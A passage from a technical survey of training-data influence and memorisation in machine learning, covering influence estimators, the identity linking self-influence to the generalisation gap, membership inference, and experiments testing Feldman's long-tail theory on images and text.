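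Normalised scores can't measure self-influence, because every example's score with itself is 1. They also lose information about size. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the plain product of gradients generally matched the results of further training better than the normalised version.

### Swapping training and test examples

Swapping the training example and the query doesn't change the score from either the influence function or TracIn. Ko and colleagues hypothesized that a similar symmetry holds in real training. Under their mirrored influence hypothesis, a training example's influence on a test example is correlated with the influence that the test example, if added to the training set, would have on the training example.

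They first tested this with logistic regression, where training has almost no randomness, on ten test examples with high loss. The correlation between the two directions was 0.998 on MNIST and 0.967 on CIFAR-10. Single examples had effects too small to measure reliably in neural networks, so they used 30 groups of training examples with increasing shares of wrong labels and found correlations of 0.964 and 0.855.

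Ko and colleagues' method, Forward-INF, is fast because it runs each training example through the network instead of computing its gradient, which took up to 11 times as long in one of their tests. It updates the finished model for a few steps to increase the loss on the test example, and runs every training example through the model before and after the update. It ranks the examples whose loss rises most as the most influential. In the leaked-data test on CIFAR-10, it ranked the right image first every time and took 0.3 minutes per query, compared with at least 10 for the other methods.

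The hypothesis can't hold in a model that fits its training data exactly. In the mirrored question, the training example is the query, and it stays in the training set when the test example is added. The test example's influence on it is therefore a cross-influence, and all cross-influences are zero under interpolation. For the two training points above, adding the unseen query to the training set would leave both of their predictions at 1, although the first point's influence on that query is 0.16. Forward-INF avoids this by not retraining on the training examples, so their predictions can change as the model is updated. Regularised logistic regression, which gave the highest correlations, usually doesn't fit every label exactly.

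### Influence as a covariance

Bayesian influence functions need neither a Hessian nor the gradient of each training example. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over models, in which a lower training loss means a higher probability. If $\beta_i$ is the weight of example $i$ in the training loss, the probability of parameters $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i\beta_i\ell(z_i;\theta))$, times a prior. Differentiating the average loss on a query with respect to $\beta_i$ gives minus the covariance of the two losses. With the sign that makes help positive, the influence is

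$$\mathrm{infl}(i,q)\approx\mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big[\ell(z_i;\theta),\,\ell(q;\theta)\big].$$

If models with lower loss on the training example also tend to have lower loss on the query, giving the example more weight will reduce the query's loss. Self-influence is the variance of the example's own loss across models, so it can't be negative.

To apply this to a particular network, Kreer and colleagues continue training it with random noise in every step and a pull towards its original trained parameters, collecting models from the surrounding region. They record every example's loss for each sampled model and compute the covariances from these losses. To first order, the result equals the influence function with damping, where the strength of the pull is the amount of damping.

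Linear regression shows what the higher-order terms add. If the loss is the squared error divided by $2s^2$, where $s^2$ is the noise variance, and the prior is flat, the covariance is

$$\frac{h_{iq}\,e_i\,e_q}{s^2}+\frac{h_{iq}^2}{2},$$

where $h_{iq}$ is the transfer weight and $e_i$ and $e_q$ are the finished model's errors. The first term is the ordinary influence function. The second is never negative, because an extra example makes the predictions more certain whatever its label. For an example with a leverage of 1, the first term of its self-influence vanishes but the second is 0.5, so the score doesn't collapse to zero. But it is the same for a correct label and a wrong one. The covariance is also still a rate of change at full weight, so the first term underestimates deletion just as before.

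In tests on CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues predicted how retraining on random subsets would change the loss on each query. The covariances did about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK and plain gradient products. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the small CIFAR-10 network and did better on a small language model, where sampling was harder. The covariance estimates also depend on settings such as the strength of the pull, and there is no established way to choose them.

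*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) computes the same covariance for any two inputs, whether or not the model trained on them. The covariance measures whether the same parameter changes affect the model's loss on both, but it isn't the influence of any training example when neither input was in the training set. Adam and colleagues use it to map how a model groups its inputs. In a network trained on modular addition and division, covariances were close to zero between the two tasks and much larger within each. For 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs, they converted the covariances to correlations, and the resulting map separated animals from objects and dogs from birds.

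When this table covers the training set, its diagonal holds each example's estimated self-influence. The sum of the diagonal is the correction term in WAIC, a criterion that estimates a model's error on new data from its training data alone.

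## Self-influence and the generalisation gap

Most models do better on their training data than on new data. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. It equals the average self-influence of the training examples, provided that self-influence is measured by replacing each example with a fresh one instead of deleting it.

### The identity and its proof

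Suppose the training set $S$ consists of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. Write $S^{(i)}$ for the same set with $z_i$ swapped for a fresh draw, and $L(\theta)$ for the expected loss on a new example. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(A(S))-\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i;A(S))\Big]=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(z_i;A(S^{(i)}))-\ell(z_i;A(S))\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the expected gap. In the first loss on the right, the model is trained on $S^{(i)}$, a set of $n$ independent draws, and evaluated on $z_i$, another draw independent of them. The expectation of this loss is therefore the expected new-data loss of a model trained on $n$ examples. The other losses on the right average to the training loss, and subtracting gives the gap.

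The proof holds for any model, loss and optimiser, but it requires the examples to be independent. Suppose a dataset has ten photographs each of many cats, and the new data will show other cats. After one photograph is replaced, nine of the same cat usually remain, so the model does better on the missing photograph than it would on an unfamiliar cat. The average self-influence is then smaller than the generalisation gap.

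Deleting $z_i$ leaves a training set of $n-1$ examples, and the loss on $z_i$ becomes the new-data loss of a model with slightly less data. The difference between the new-data losses with $n-1$ and with $n$ examples is the average influence of a training example on an unseen query. So, with leave-one-out influence,

$$\text{expected gap}=\text{average self-influence}-\text{average out-of-sample influence}.$$

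A model that predicts the mean of five numbers drawn from a distribution with variance 1 has an expected squared error of 0.8 on those numbers and 1.2 on a new one, a gap of 0.4. If one number is left out, the mean of the other four has an expected squared error of 1.25 on both the left-out number and a new one. The average self-influence is therefore $1.25-0.8=0.45$, and the average influence on an unseen number is $1.25-1.2=0.05$.

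### Algorithmic stability

The identity comes from research on algorithmic stability, which studies how much a trained model changes when one training example changes. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) proves both versions in one lemma and traces the approach to work by Devroye, Rogers and Wagner in the 1970s. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) calls the replacement average "average-RO" stability, short for replace-one, and proves that it shrinks at the same rate as the expected gap.

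*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an expectation over training sets can be far from the true value for a particular set. In the five-point regression, the average leave-one-out self-influence is 17.2, and the bad example at $x=9$ accounts for 93% of it. Another sample of five might contain no such example.

Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted guarantees that hold for most training sets. For a loss between 0 and $M$, they prove that the expected squared difference between the new-data loss and the training loss is at most

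$$\frac{M^2}{2n}+3M\,\mathbb{E}\big|\ell(z_i;A(S))-\ell(z_i;A(S^{(i)}))\big|.$$

They prove the same bound for the leave-one-out error, except that the expectation is of the absolute change in loss on an unseen query when one training example is deleted. The leave-one-out error is the average loss on each training example of a model trained without it. Self-influence thus limits how misleading the training loss can be, and out-of-sample influence does the same for the leave-one-out error.

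Suppose a classifier trained on 10,000 examples gets all of them right but is wrong on 20% of new ones. The average self-influence is then about 0.2, and the bound for the training error is too large to be useful. But if deleting one training example changes the correctness of only 0.1% of predictions on unseen queries, the leave-one-out estimate of the error rate on new examples has a typical error of at most 5.5 percentage points.

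### A correction from one training run

Litman and Guo restated the identity in 2026 as part of their theory of neural networks and extended the deletion version to larger groups. When $k$ examples are left out at a time, the average loss on the left-out examples exactly equals, in expectation, the new-data loss of a model trained on $n-k$ examples.

Retraining for every example takes a lot of compute, so they derive a first-order estimate from a single run. The estimate is the training loss, plus the average estimated self-influence, minus the average estimated cross-influence. The cross-influence term appears because they keep the total weight of the training set constant, so deleting one example gives every other example slightly more weight.

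Litman and Guo also use the idea to change training itself. A step on a batch of $b$ examples lowers the batch's loss partly because each example's gradient agrees with itself, which doesn't help on new data. For one parameter, let $\mu$ be the mean gradient over the batch and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The average product of the gradients of two different examples is

$$\mu^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{b-1},$$

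and their rule updates the parameter only when this is positive. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −1, the mean is 1 and ordinary training would move the parameter. But the product is −3, so a step that helps either example hurts the other.

They tested a smoothed version of this rule on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often fit the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The network reached 95% accuracy on unseen problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard optimiser. The theory behind the rule assumes that each batch is new to the network, which is no longer true once training begins a second pass through the data.

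### Older corrections to the training loss

Statisticians had been correcting training losses for decades before this, and several of their corrections also add up self-influences.

The statistician Bradley Efron asked how much worse a model would do on fresh labels for the same inputs. Let $\hat y_i$ be the fitted value and $y_i'$ a fresh label. The old and new labels have the same mean and variance, but only the old one can be correlated with the fitted value, so expanding the squares leaves

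$$\mathbb{E}(y_i'-\hat y_i)^2-\mathbb{E}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i).$$

Efron's covariance penalty is twice the covariance between an example's label and its own prediction, averaged over the $n$ training examples. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) describes the penalty as a "sum of self-influence terms". In least squares with $p$ parameters and noise variance $\sigma^2$, each covariance is $\sigma^2$ times the example's leverage, and the penalty is $2\sigma^2p/n$.

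The number of coefficients isn't always a good guide to the penalty. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares two methods for choosing input variables. Best subset selection searches through combinations of variables, while the lasso penalises large coefficients until some become zero. Even when both keep the same number of variables on average, best subset selection generally has a far more optimistic training error.

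The covariance penalty also doesn't distinguish between interpolating models. If every fitted value equals its label, the penalty is $2\sigma^2$ however well the model predicts at new inputs. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) extends the underlying measure of complexity to new inputs by inferring complexity from an estimate of prediction error.

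Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, does cover new inputs. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) gives its estimate of the gap as

$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{Tr}(\bar H^{-1}C),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian and $C$ is the covariance of the examples' gradients. If both come from the training data, this is the average of $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$, with $H=n\bar H$ the Hessian of the total loss. In other words, it is the average self-influence according to the influence function.

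Like the influence function, Takeuchi's information criterion falls to zero when a model fits every label exactly under squared error, however large the generalisation gap is. The 2019 paper avoids this problem by defining both matrices on the true data distribution, but this requires data the model hasn't seen. It also discards the smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian, because most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero in deep networks and inverting them would be unstable. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) finds that the criterion tracks the gap well in networks whose tangent kernel changes little during training.

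WAIC's penalty is the sum of the diagonal of the loss covariance table, so it needs no Hessian. Plummer interprets each term as the local influence of one observation, meaning how sensitive the fitted distribution over models is to a small change in that observation's weight. An alternative penalty for DIC, an older Bayesian criterion, sums leverages instead. An example with a surprising label therefore raises WAIC's penalty, but in a linear model it doesn't affect this DIC penalty.

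In *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Arbitrary Loss Functions*, Iba and Yano (2022) extend the idea to models trained with one loss and evaluated with another. Their correction for each example is the covariance between its training loss and its evaluation loss across the sampled models. They derive it by expanding the leave-one-out loss in the example's weight and keeping the first-order term. The correction can be biased when the prior is very strong, though in a simple model they remove the bias by including a share of the prior in each example's training loss.

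The table compares these corrections with the true gap for the mean of five numbers. It gives expected values, with WAIC's penalty doubled to put it on the scale of squared error.

| Quantity | Contribution of example $i$ | Average |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | Change in loss when the example is replaced | 0.40 |
| Leave-one-out self-influence | Change in loss when the example is deleted | 0.45 |
| Efron's covariance penalty | $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)$ | 0.40 |
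| Takeuchi's criterion, from training data | $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$ | 0.32 |
| WAIC (known noise, flat prior) | Variance of the example's loss across models | 0.36 |

Takeuchi's criterion and WAIC both come out low because they use ordinary residuals, though WAIC's second-order term makes up part of the difference.

### Detecting whether an example was in the training set

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in the model's training data. This matters when membership is itself private, as in a dataset of patients with one disease. The simplest attack labels an example a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. If the model's accuracy is 100% on training data and 80% on new data, this attack labels all members and 80% of non-members as members. The difference between those two rates, 20 percentage points, is the generalisation gap.

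That average can hide a few examples that are very easy to detect. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore calculated the expected gap for one fixed example in linear regression, with the other $n-1$ examples drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. The answer depends on two properties of the example:

- its structural error $\varepsilon_i$, which is its label minus the prediction of the true model
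- its population leverage $\bar h_i=x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, which measures how unusual its input is in the whole population.

Unlike ordinary leverage, population leverage can exceed 1, and its average is $p$. To first order, the expected difference between the example's loss without it in training and its loss with it is

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon_i^2\,\bar h_i}{n-p}.$$

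This follows from the exact self-influence in linear regression. When leverage is small, that self-influence is about twice the leverage times the squared leave-one-out residual. The example's ordinary leverage is about $\bar h_i/(n-p)$, and its leave-one-out residual is close to $\varepsilon_i$. Averaged over the population, the formula gives $2\sigma^2p/(n-p)$, which is close to Efron's penalty when $n$ is much larger than $p$.

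To see why this difference determines how easy the example is to detect, compare two movements of its prediction. Including the example moves the prediction towards its label by about $\varepsilon_i\bar h_i/(n-p)$. But the prediction also varies from one training set to another, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{\bar h_i/(n-p)}$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{|\varepsilon_i|}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\bar h_i}{n-p}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{expected gap}}{2\sigma^2}}.$$

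A larger expected gap therefore means that the effect of membership stands out more clearly from ordinary variation.

With 1,000 training examples, 10 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, an example with $\varepsilon_i=1$ and $\bar h_i=10$ has an expected gap of 0.02, and including it in training moves the model's prediction for it by 0.1 standard deviations. If members and non-members were equally common, the best loss-based attack would guess its membership correctly only about 52% of the time. For an example with $\varepsilon_i=3$ and $\bar h_i=20$, the expected gap is 0.36, the prediction moves by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the attack would be correct about 58% of the time.

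For deep networks, Dorseuil and colleagues applied the influence function to the last layer only, with and without dividing by one minus the leverage. They compared the results with LiRA, a strong attack that trains many other models, 200 in this case, to estimate how each example's loss depends on whether the model was trained on it. They took the 1% of examples most vulnerable to LiRA and measured what share of them each last-layer score ranked in its top 5%, where a random ranking would find 5%.

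| Data and model | Training loss | Gradient length | Last-layer influence, divided by one minus leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 36.8% |
| Blood-cell images, classifier on fixed features | 74.3% | 82.3% | 90.4% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 74.9% |
| Film reviews, BERT with all layers trained | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% |
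| Film reviews, classifier on fixed BERT features | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

The influence score beat the training loss in seven of their eight settings. The exception was the classifier on fixed BERT features, which they suspect had learned very little. Scoring every example took between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the time needed to train LiRA's 200 models. Influence functions for the whole network, which they tried in two settings, were slower and found fewer of the vulnerable examples.

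Last-layer scores are better suited to ranking examples than to measuring their self-influence. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, they missed most of the self-influence. The scores can still pick out unusual, badly fitted examples, which tend to be the vulnerable ones.

### Equal test loss, different gaps

The average self-influence gives the size of the gap but not the level of loss on new data. Suppose a photo classifier is wrong on 8% of its training photographs and 10% of new ones. Now attach a table that stores every training photograph with its label and overrides the classifier whenever it sees an exact match. New photographs never match exactly, so the error on them stays the same:

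| Model | Training error | Error on new photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 8% | 10% | 2 points |
| Classifier with table | 0% | 10% | 10 points |

If examples are replaced, the table makes the average self-influence five times as large without changing any example's influence on any unseen photograph. Someone who saw only the generalisation gaps might wrongly conclude that the classifier with the table was worse.

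The gap can be negative. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, the model is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss on a number is 1 if it is on the list and 0 otherwise. A method that lists its training numbers has a training loss of 1. But a new number from a continuous distribution has no chance of being on the list, so the loss on new data is 0 and the gap is −1. A method that always returns an empty list also has a loss of 0 on new data, but its gap is 0.

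The loss on new data depends on the training loss as well as the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a method's expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable by at most its expected gap plus the expected amount by which its training loss exceeds the minimum. A small gap therefore ensures a near-best expected loss on new data only when the method also fits its training data nearly as well as possible.

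The gap also doesn't show which training examples help on unseen queries. The cat labelled "chair" and a correctly labelled photograph of a rare dog can add about the same amount to the gap in accuracy, even though the cat can harm predictions on unseen photographs and the dog can improve them. Feldman's long-tail explanation of memorisation is that fitting rare examples helps on similar unseen ones. This is a claim about out-of-sample influence, so it has to be tested on unseen queries.

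## Whether memorised examples help on unseen ones

### One example of a rare kind

A category such as "bird" contains many smaller groups, such as different species, or birds photographed in flight, close up or half hidden by leaves. Feldman calls these groups subpopulations. A few are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. This pattern is called a long tail. Any training set with a long tail will include some subpopulations with only one example. If a model can't infer that example's label from the rest of the data, it can only get the label right by memorising it.

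Whether memorising an example helps on unseen data depends on how rare its subpopulation is. With $n$ training examples, a subpopulation with frequency $1/n$ accounts for one training example on average and one in every $n$ unseen queries, so memorising that example can help on those queries. If the frequency is far lower, another member will almost never appear. Feldman's central point is that one example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a training algorithm is only guaranteed to fit the useful examples if it fits the useless ones too.

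Suppose a tenth of all photographs belong to 1,000 rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. Another tenth are oddities from 100,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, about 368 will be the only example of a rare subpopulation, and about 990 will be the only example of an oddity's subpopulation. If memorising a photograph takes the model from wrong to right on its whole subpopulation, memorising all 1,358 reduces the error on new photographs by 3.8 percentage points. The 368 photographs from rare subpopulations account for 3.7 of those points, but they can't be distinguished from the 990 oddities using the training set alone.

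Feldman proves a general version for a simplified model in which each subpopulation is a single point with a random frequency $\alpha$:

$$\text{expected error}\;\ge\;\text{best achievable error}+\tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons the model gets wrong}],$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

A singleton is a point that appears exactly once in the training set. A point with frequency $\alpha$ does so with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. So $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a point that appeared once, and therefore the average amount that getting it wrong adds to the error. In the photograph example it is $0.28/n$. Feldman also considers 50,000 points and 50,000 training examples, with each point's frequency proportional to one over its rank. There $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and 17% of the training examples are singletons.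 With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a model that fails to fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

The argument depends on enough subpopulations having a frequency near $1/n$. If hardly any do, $\tau_1$ is negligible and memorising singletons gains almost nothing. The conclusion still holds when some labels are wrong, as long as the label on a singleton is still the one most likely to be right. But for the cat labelled "chair", thousands of correctly labelled cats already show what the label should be. Feldman notes that memorising the wrong label in such cases is unnecessary and can do harm.

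Some early evidence came from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the model. In results Feldman cites, private training lowered networks' accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Private training also adds noise to everything else the model learns, so lost memorisation may explain only part of the drop.

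### From a memorised example to its neighbours

Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so fitting a training photograph is useful only if it also changes predictions for similar ones. Feldman assumes this explicitly and calls it coupling, meaning that the model's prediction for one member of a subpopulation must be correlated with its prediction for another. The lookup table from the previous section has no coupling.

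The regression formulas show what coupling requires. In a model that fits its training data exactly, an example's leave-one-out residual is also the change in its own prediction, so

$$\text{change on an unseen query}=\text{transfer weight}\times\text{change in the example's own prediction}.$$

The invented figures below apply this to four training photographs. Each row shows how much a photograph changes the model's score for its label, first on the photograph itself and then on the most similar unseen photograph.

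| Training photograph | Change on itself | Transfer weight | Change on the unseen photograph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tabby, "cat" | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 | Almost none |
| Rare breed, "dog" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | Helps |
| Unrecognisable blur, "dog" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | Almost none |
| Cat labelled "chair" | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Harms |

The tabby can't have much influence on any query, because the model has already learned what the tabby shows from the other photographs. High self-influence is necessary but not sufficient for a large effect on other examples. The blurred photograph isn't similar to any unseen one, and the mislabelled cat pushes the model towards the wrong answer on similar photographs.

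Memorisation is not strictly necessary for a training example to affect unseen ones. A transfer weight well above 1 can turn a small change on the training example into a large one elsewhere, as happens far from the data in linear regression. A memorisation score based on accuracy can also miss a change. If a model classifies the tabby correctly whether or not it was trained on it, the tabby's score is zero, but including the tabby might still correct the model's prediction on a borderline unseen cat.

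### Removing the memorised photographs

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang tested the long-tail theory on real data. They estimated a memorisation score for every training photograph using the subset method described earlier, removed those that scored above a threshold and trained new networks on the rest. For comparison, they removed the same number of photographs at random.

About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random photographs lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen photographs are easy and contribute nothing individually. The comparison probably understates the difference, because a random 32% of the training set also includes about a third of the memorised photographs.

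Still, the effect per photograph is small. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs. Removing about 410,000 of the training photographs led to about 1,700 fewer correct answers on the test set, or one for every 240 removed. Many of the memorised photographs may not improve test accuracy at all. Feldman and Zhang found that those with scores near 1 were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures.

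The experiment also can't separate the benefit of training on a photograph from the benefit of memorising it. Deleting a photograph of a rare dog removes its label and whatever the network could have learned from the fur, pose or background without memorising anything. A direct test would keep the photograph in the training set but prevent the network from memorising it.

### Training photographs that decide a test answer

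The theory also implies that a single memorised photograph should sometimes have a large effect on a model's prediction for a particular test photograph. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test photographs with the same label, where the training photograph had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test photograph.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
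|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in them | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

At this threshold, 87% to 94% of the affected test images depended on a single training image. This matters for the theory because a subpopulation with several training examples would be easier to tell from noise. MNIST has few pairs because its digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

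Feldman and Zhang then trained 100 new networks on the full CIFAR-100 training set and 100 without any of the training photographs in the pairs. Removing those photographs lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test photographs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Removing at most 1,015 photographs, or 2% of the training set, therefore led to about 250 fewer correct answers. Because the networks were new, the result doesn't depend on lucky estimates in the original search.

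However, the search covered only highly memorised training photographs, so the pairs can't show that influence requires memorisation. It also kept only positive influences within a class, so it would have missed a mislabelled photograph that worsened predictions on similar photographs.

Another concern is that some test photographs are near-copies of training photographs. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 10% of CIFAR-100's test images and 3.3% of CIFAR-10's have duplicates in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues also found such pairs in CIFAR-10 by asking crowd workers to check the pairs that datamodels ranked as most influential. In Feldman and Zhang's results, influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session.

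These pairs support the mechanism, since memorising a photograph helps on a copy of it, but they exaggerate the benefit. Outside a benchmark, a new photograph would be extremely unlikely to come from the same session as a training photograph, so memorising the training photograph would rarely help. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of the pairs in that range looked very similar but did not come from the same set. It is unknown how much of the 2.54-point loss came from near-duplicates.

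Other network designs gave similar sets of memorised photographs and influential pairs, but training only the last layer missed nearly all the memorised photographs. The last-layer models averaged 75.8% accuracy, higher than the 72.3% of networks trained entirely on the same subsets, because their earlier layers had already learned from the whole training set. They produced 457 influential pairs, but in most of them the two photographs looked nothing alike.

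Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which give a memorised photograph a representation close to those of others in its class. These layers would presumably give a similar representation to an unseen photograph that resembles the memorised one, which would explain how memorising one helps the model classify the other.

### The same question in text

Zhang and colleagues looked for influence on unseen text without first restricting the search to memorised documents. For each training document, they compared its self-influence with its largest influence on any document in a validation set, which the models had not trained on. Documents with low self-influence never had much effect. Those with a large effect generally had high self-influence, but many documents with high self-influence had little effect on any validation document.

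Some of their pairs from news data illustrate the transfer weight, which is roughly equivalent to a document's influence on the unseen text divided by its self-influence.

| Relation between the two texts | Self-influence of the training text | Influence on the unseen text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical articles at almost identical web addresses | 0.378 | 0.378 | 1.00 |
| Nearly identical reports about a papal memoir | 0.165 | 0.121 | 0.73 |
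| Reports of one ice hockey match, worded slightly differently | 0.144 | 0.067 | 0.47 |
| Reports of one turkey recall, one with far more detail | 0.209 | 0.036 | 0.17 |

The turkey report had higher self-influence than the papal or hockey reports, but it affected its unseen counterpart less than they affected theirs. Much of what the model had memorised from the turkey report was product codes and dates that the unseen article didn't contain.

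The largest effect a document had on unseen text dropped sharply when its self-influence was above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these documents are low-quality text that can't help elsewhere. Documents in capital letters, flattened tables and mixtures of languages often had high self-influence. Others may hold useful information that wasn't relevant to the much smaller validation set. This second explanation is a problem for any such study, because a finite test set can show that an example helps but can't rule out that it would help on other text.

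The models had about 112 million parameters and were trained for 60 passes through their data. Their overall accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five passes, while memorisation kept growing. This doesn't prove that memorisation caused the decline, but most of the later memorisation can't have helped much with unseen text.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* repeats the removal experiment on three text classification tasks, using influence functions to estimate self-influence. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. In the most memorised tenth of the negative reviews, 36% of phrases were positive on average, compared with 23% across all negative reviews. A typical review in that tenth praised the film's premise but criticised the rest.

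Removing the most memorised 30% of training reviews lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 points for removing a random 30%. On the 1,821 test reviews, that is about 26 more errors in the first case and 13 in the second. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. So the result for images carries over to text, though the differences are modest and the study didn't trace them to particular test examples.

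### Memorised parts in new combinations

A memorised example may also help on queries that don't closely resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a linear model in which each example contains a few features and its label is the sum of their values. If a rare feature appears in one training example, alongside common features whose values the model has learned from other examples, fitting the label exactly forces the model to assign the remainder to the rare feature. This remainder is the feature's correct value if the label has no noise. Once the model has learned two rare features this way, it can predict the label of a query that combines them, even if they never appeared together in training. If the labels are noisy, the error grows with the number of rare features in the query.

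Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that had to add up the values of three pictures. Most of the pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each with its own value and each shown only once in training. The test queries combined two of these ten characters. They trained each network without weight decay, so that it memorised the training data, and again with strong weight decay to prevent memorisation.

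| How the network combines the pictures | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The last network also fitted its training data almost perfectly, with a training loss of 0.002, but it couldn't combine what it had memorised in a new way. In the factorisation, the networks differed in their transfer weights, which depended on their design.

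The test characters had all appeared in training, so only the combinations were new. Strong weight decay also affects much more than memorisation. The experiment therefore shows that memorised parts can be reused, but gives only a rough idea of how much losing them would hurt performance.

### Mislabelled examples

Label errors and rare examples both have high self-influence because the rest of the data doesn't predict their labels. Ranking by self-influence found label errors well in the MNIST test described earlier, but MNIST has few rare subpopulations whose examples would also rank near the top.

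On CIFAR-100, 36% of the training photographs have a memorisation score of at least 0.25. Feldman says that few labels in most benchmarks are wrong, so most of these photographs are probably unusual or hard to classify rather than mislabelled. Deleting them all as suspected errors would also remove the rare examples that help most. Usynin and colleagues likewise note that nearly all examples in the long tail have high self-influence, but only some of them affect any test example.

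Other evidence can sometimes distinguish a rare but valid example from a mislabelled one. According to *APEX* (2026), earlier research found that networks learn unusual but valid examples differently from noisy ones during training. Influence on unseen queries should also distinguish them, but measuring it requires unseen examples of the right kind with checked labels, and for the rarest subpopulations there may be none.

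In some datasets, the harmful memorised examples seem to outweigh the useful ones. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They scored how strongly each pair was memorised by comparing how well the image and caption match in a model trained on the pair and in one trained without it. They gave 500 of 5,000 pairs wrong captions, and these had an average score of 0.586, against 0.440 for the rest. Removing wrongly captioned and unusual pairs from training improved the model's performance on other data.

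This is the opposite of what happened on ImageNet, but it doesn't contradict the long-tail theory, because Feldman's argument applies only when the given label is the most likely one, and many web captions are vague or wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also warns that memorising errors may make a model worse when the noise rate is high.

### When memorising replaces learning

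Memorisation can also do harm when every label is correct. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels. In its training data, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, but in the test data each animal is equally common on both. The link between animal and background is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in training but not in general.

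If the background is easier to learn than the shape of the animal, the model learns the background first. It then classifies most training photographs correctly but misclassifies the cows on sand. It could fix these errors by learning what cows look like. But if each photograph also contains meaningless details of its own, such as an arrangement of pebbles, the model can use those instead. Once it has memorised the exceptions, it has no training errors left to learn from.

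Bayat and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier as the training set grows. The model fits every training example whether or not the examples contain the meaningless details. It relies on the animal when there are no such details, and classifies unseen examples correctly. If there are enough of them and the background is easy enough to learn, the model predicts from the background alone and gets every unseen cow on sand wrong, despite having memorised every such cow in training.

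In the factorisation, those cow photographs have large residuals but transfer weights close to zero, because no unseen photograph contains the same pebbles. Deleting one of them wouldn't improve the model, so its out-of-sample influence would be near zero rather than negative. The harm comes from how the model fits the exceptions, and it isn't visible in any single column of the influence matrix.

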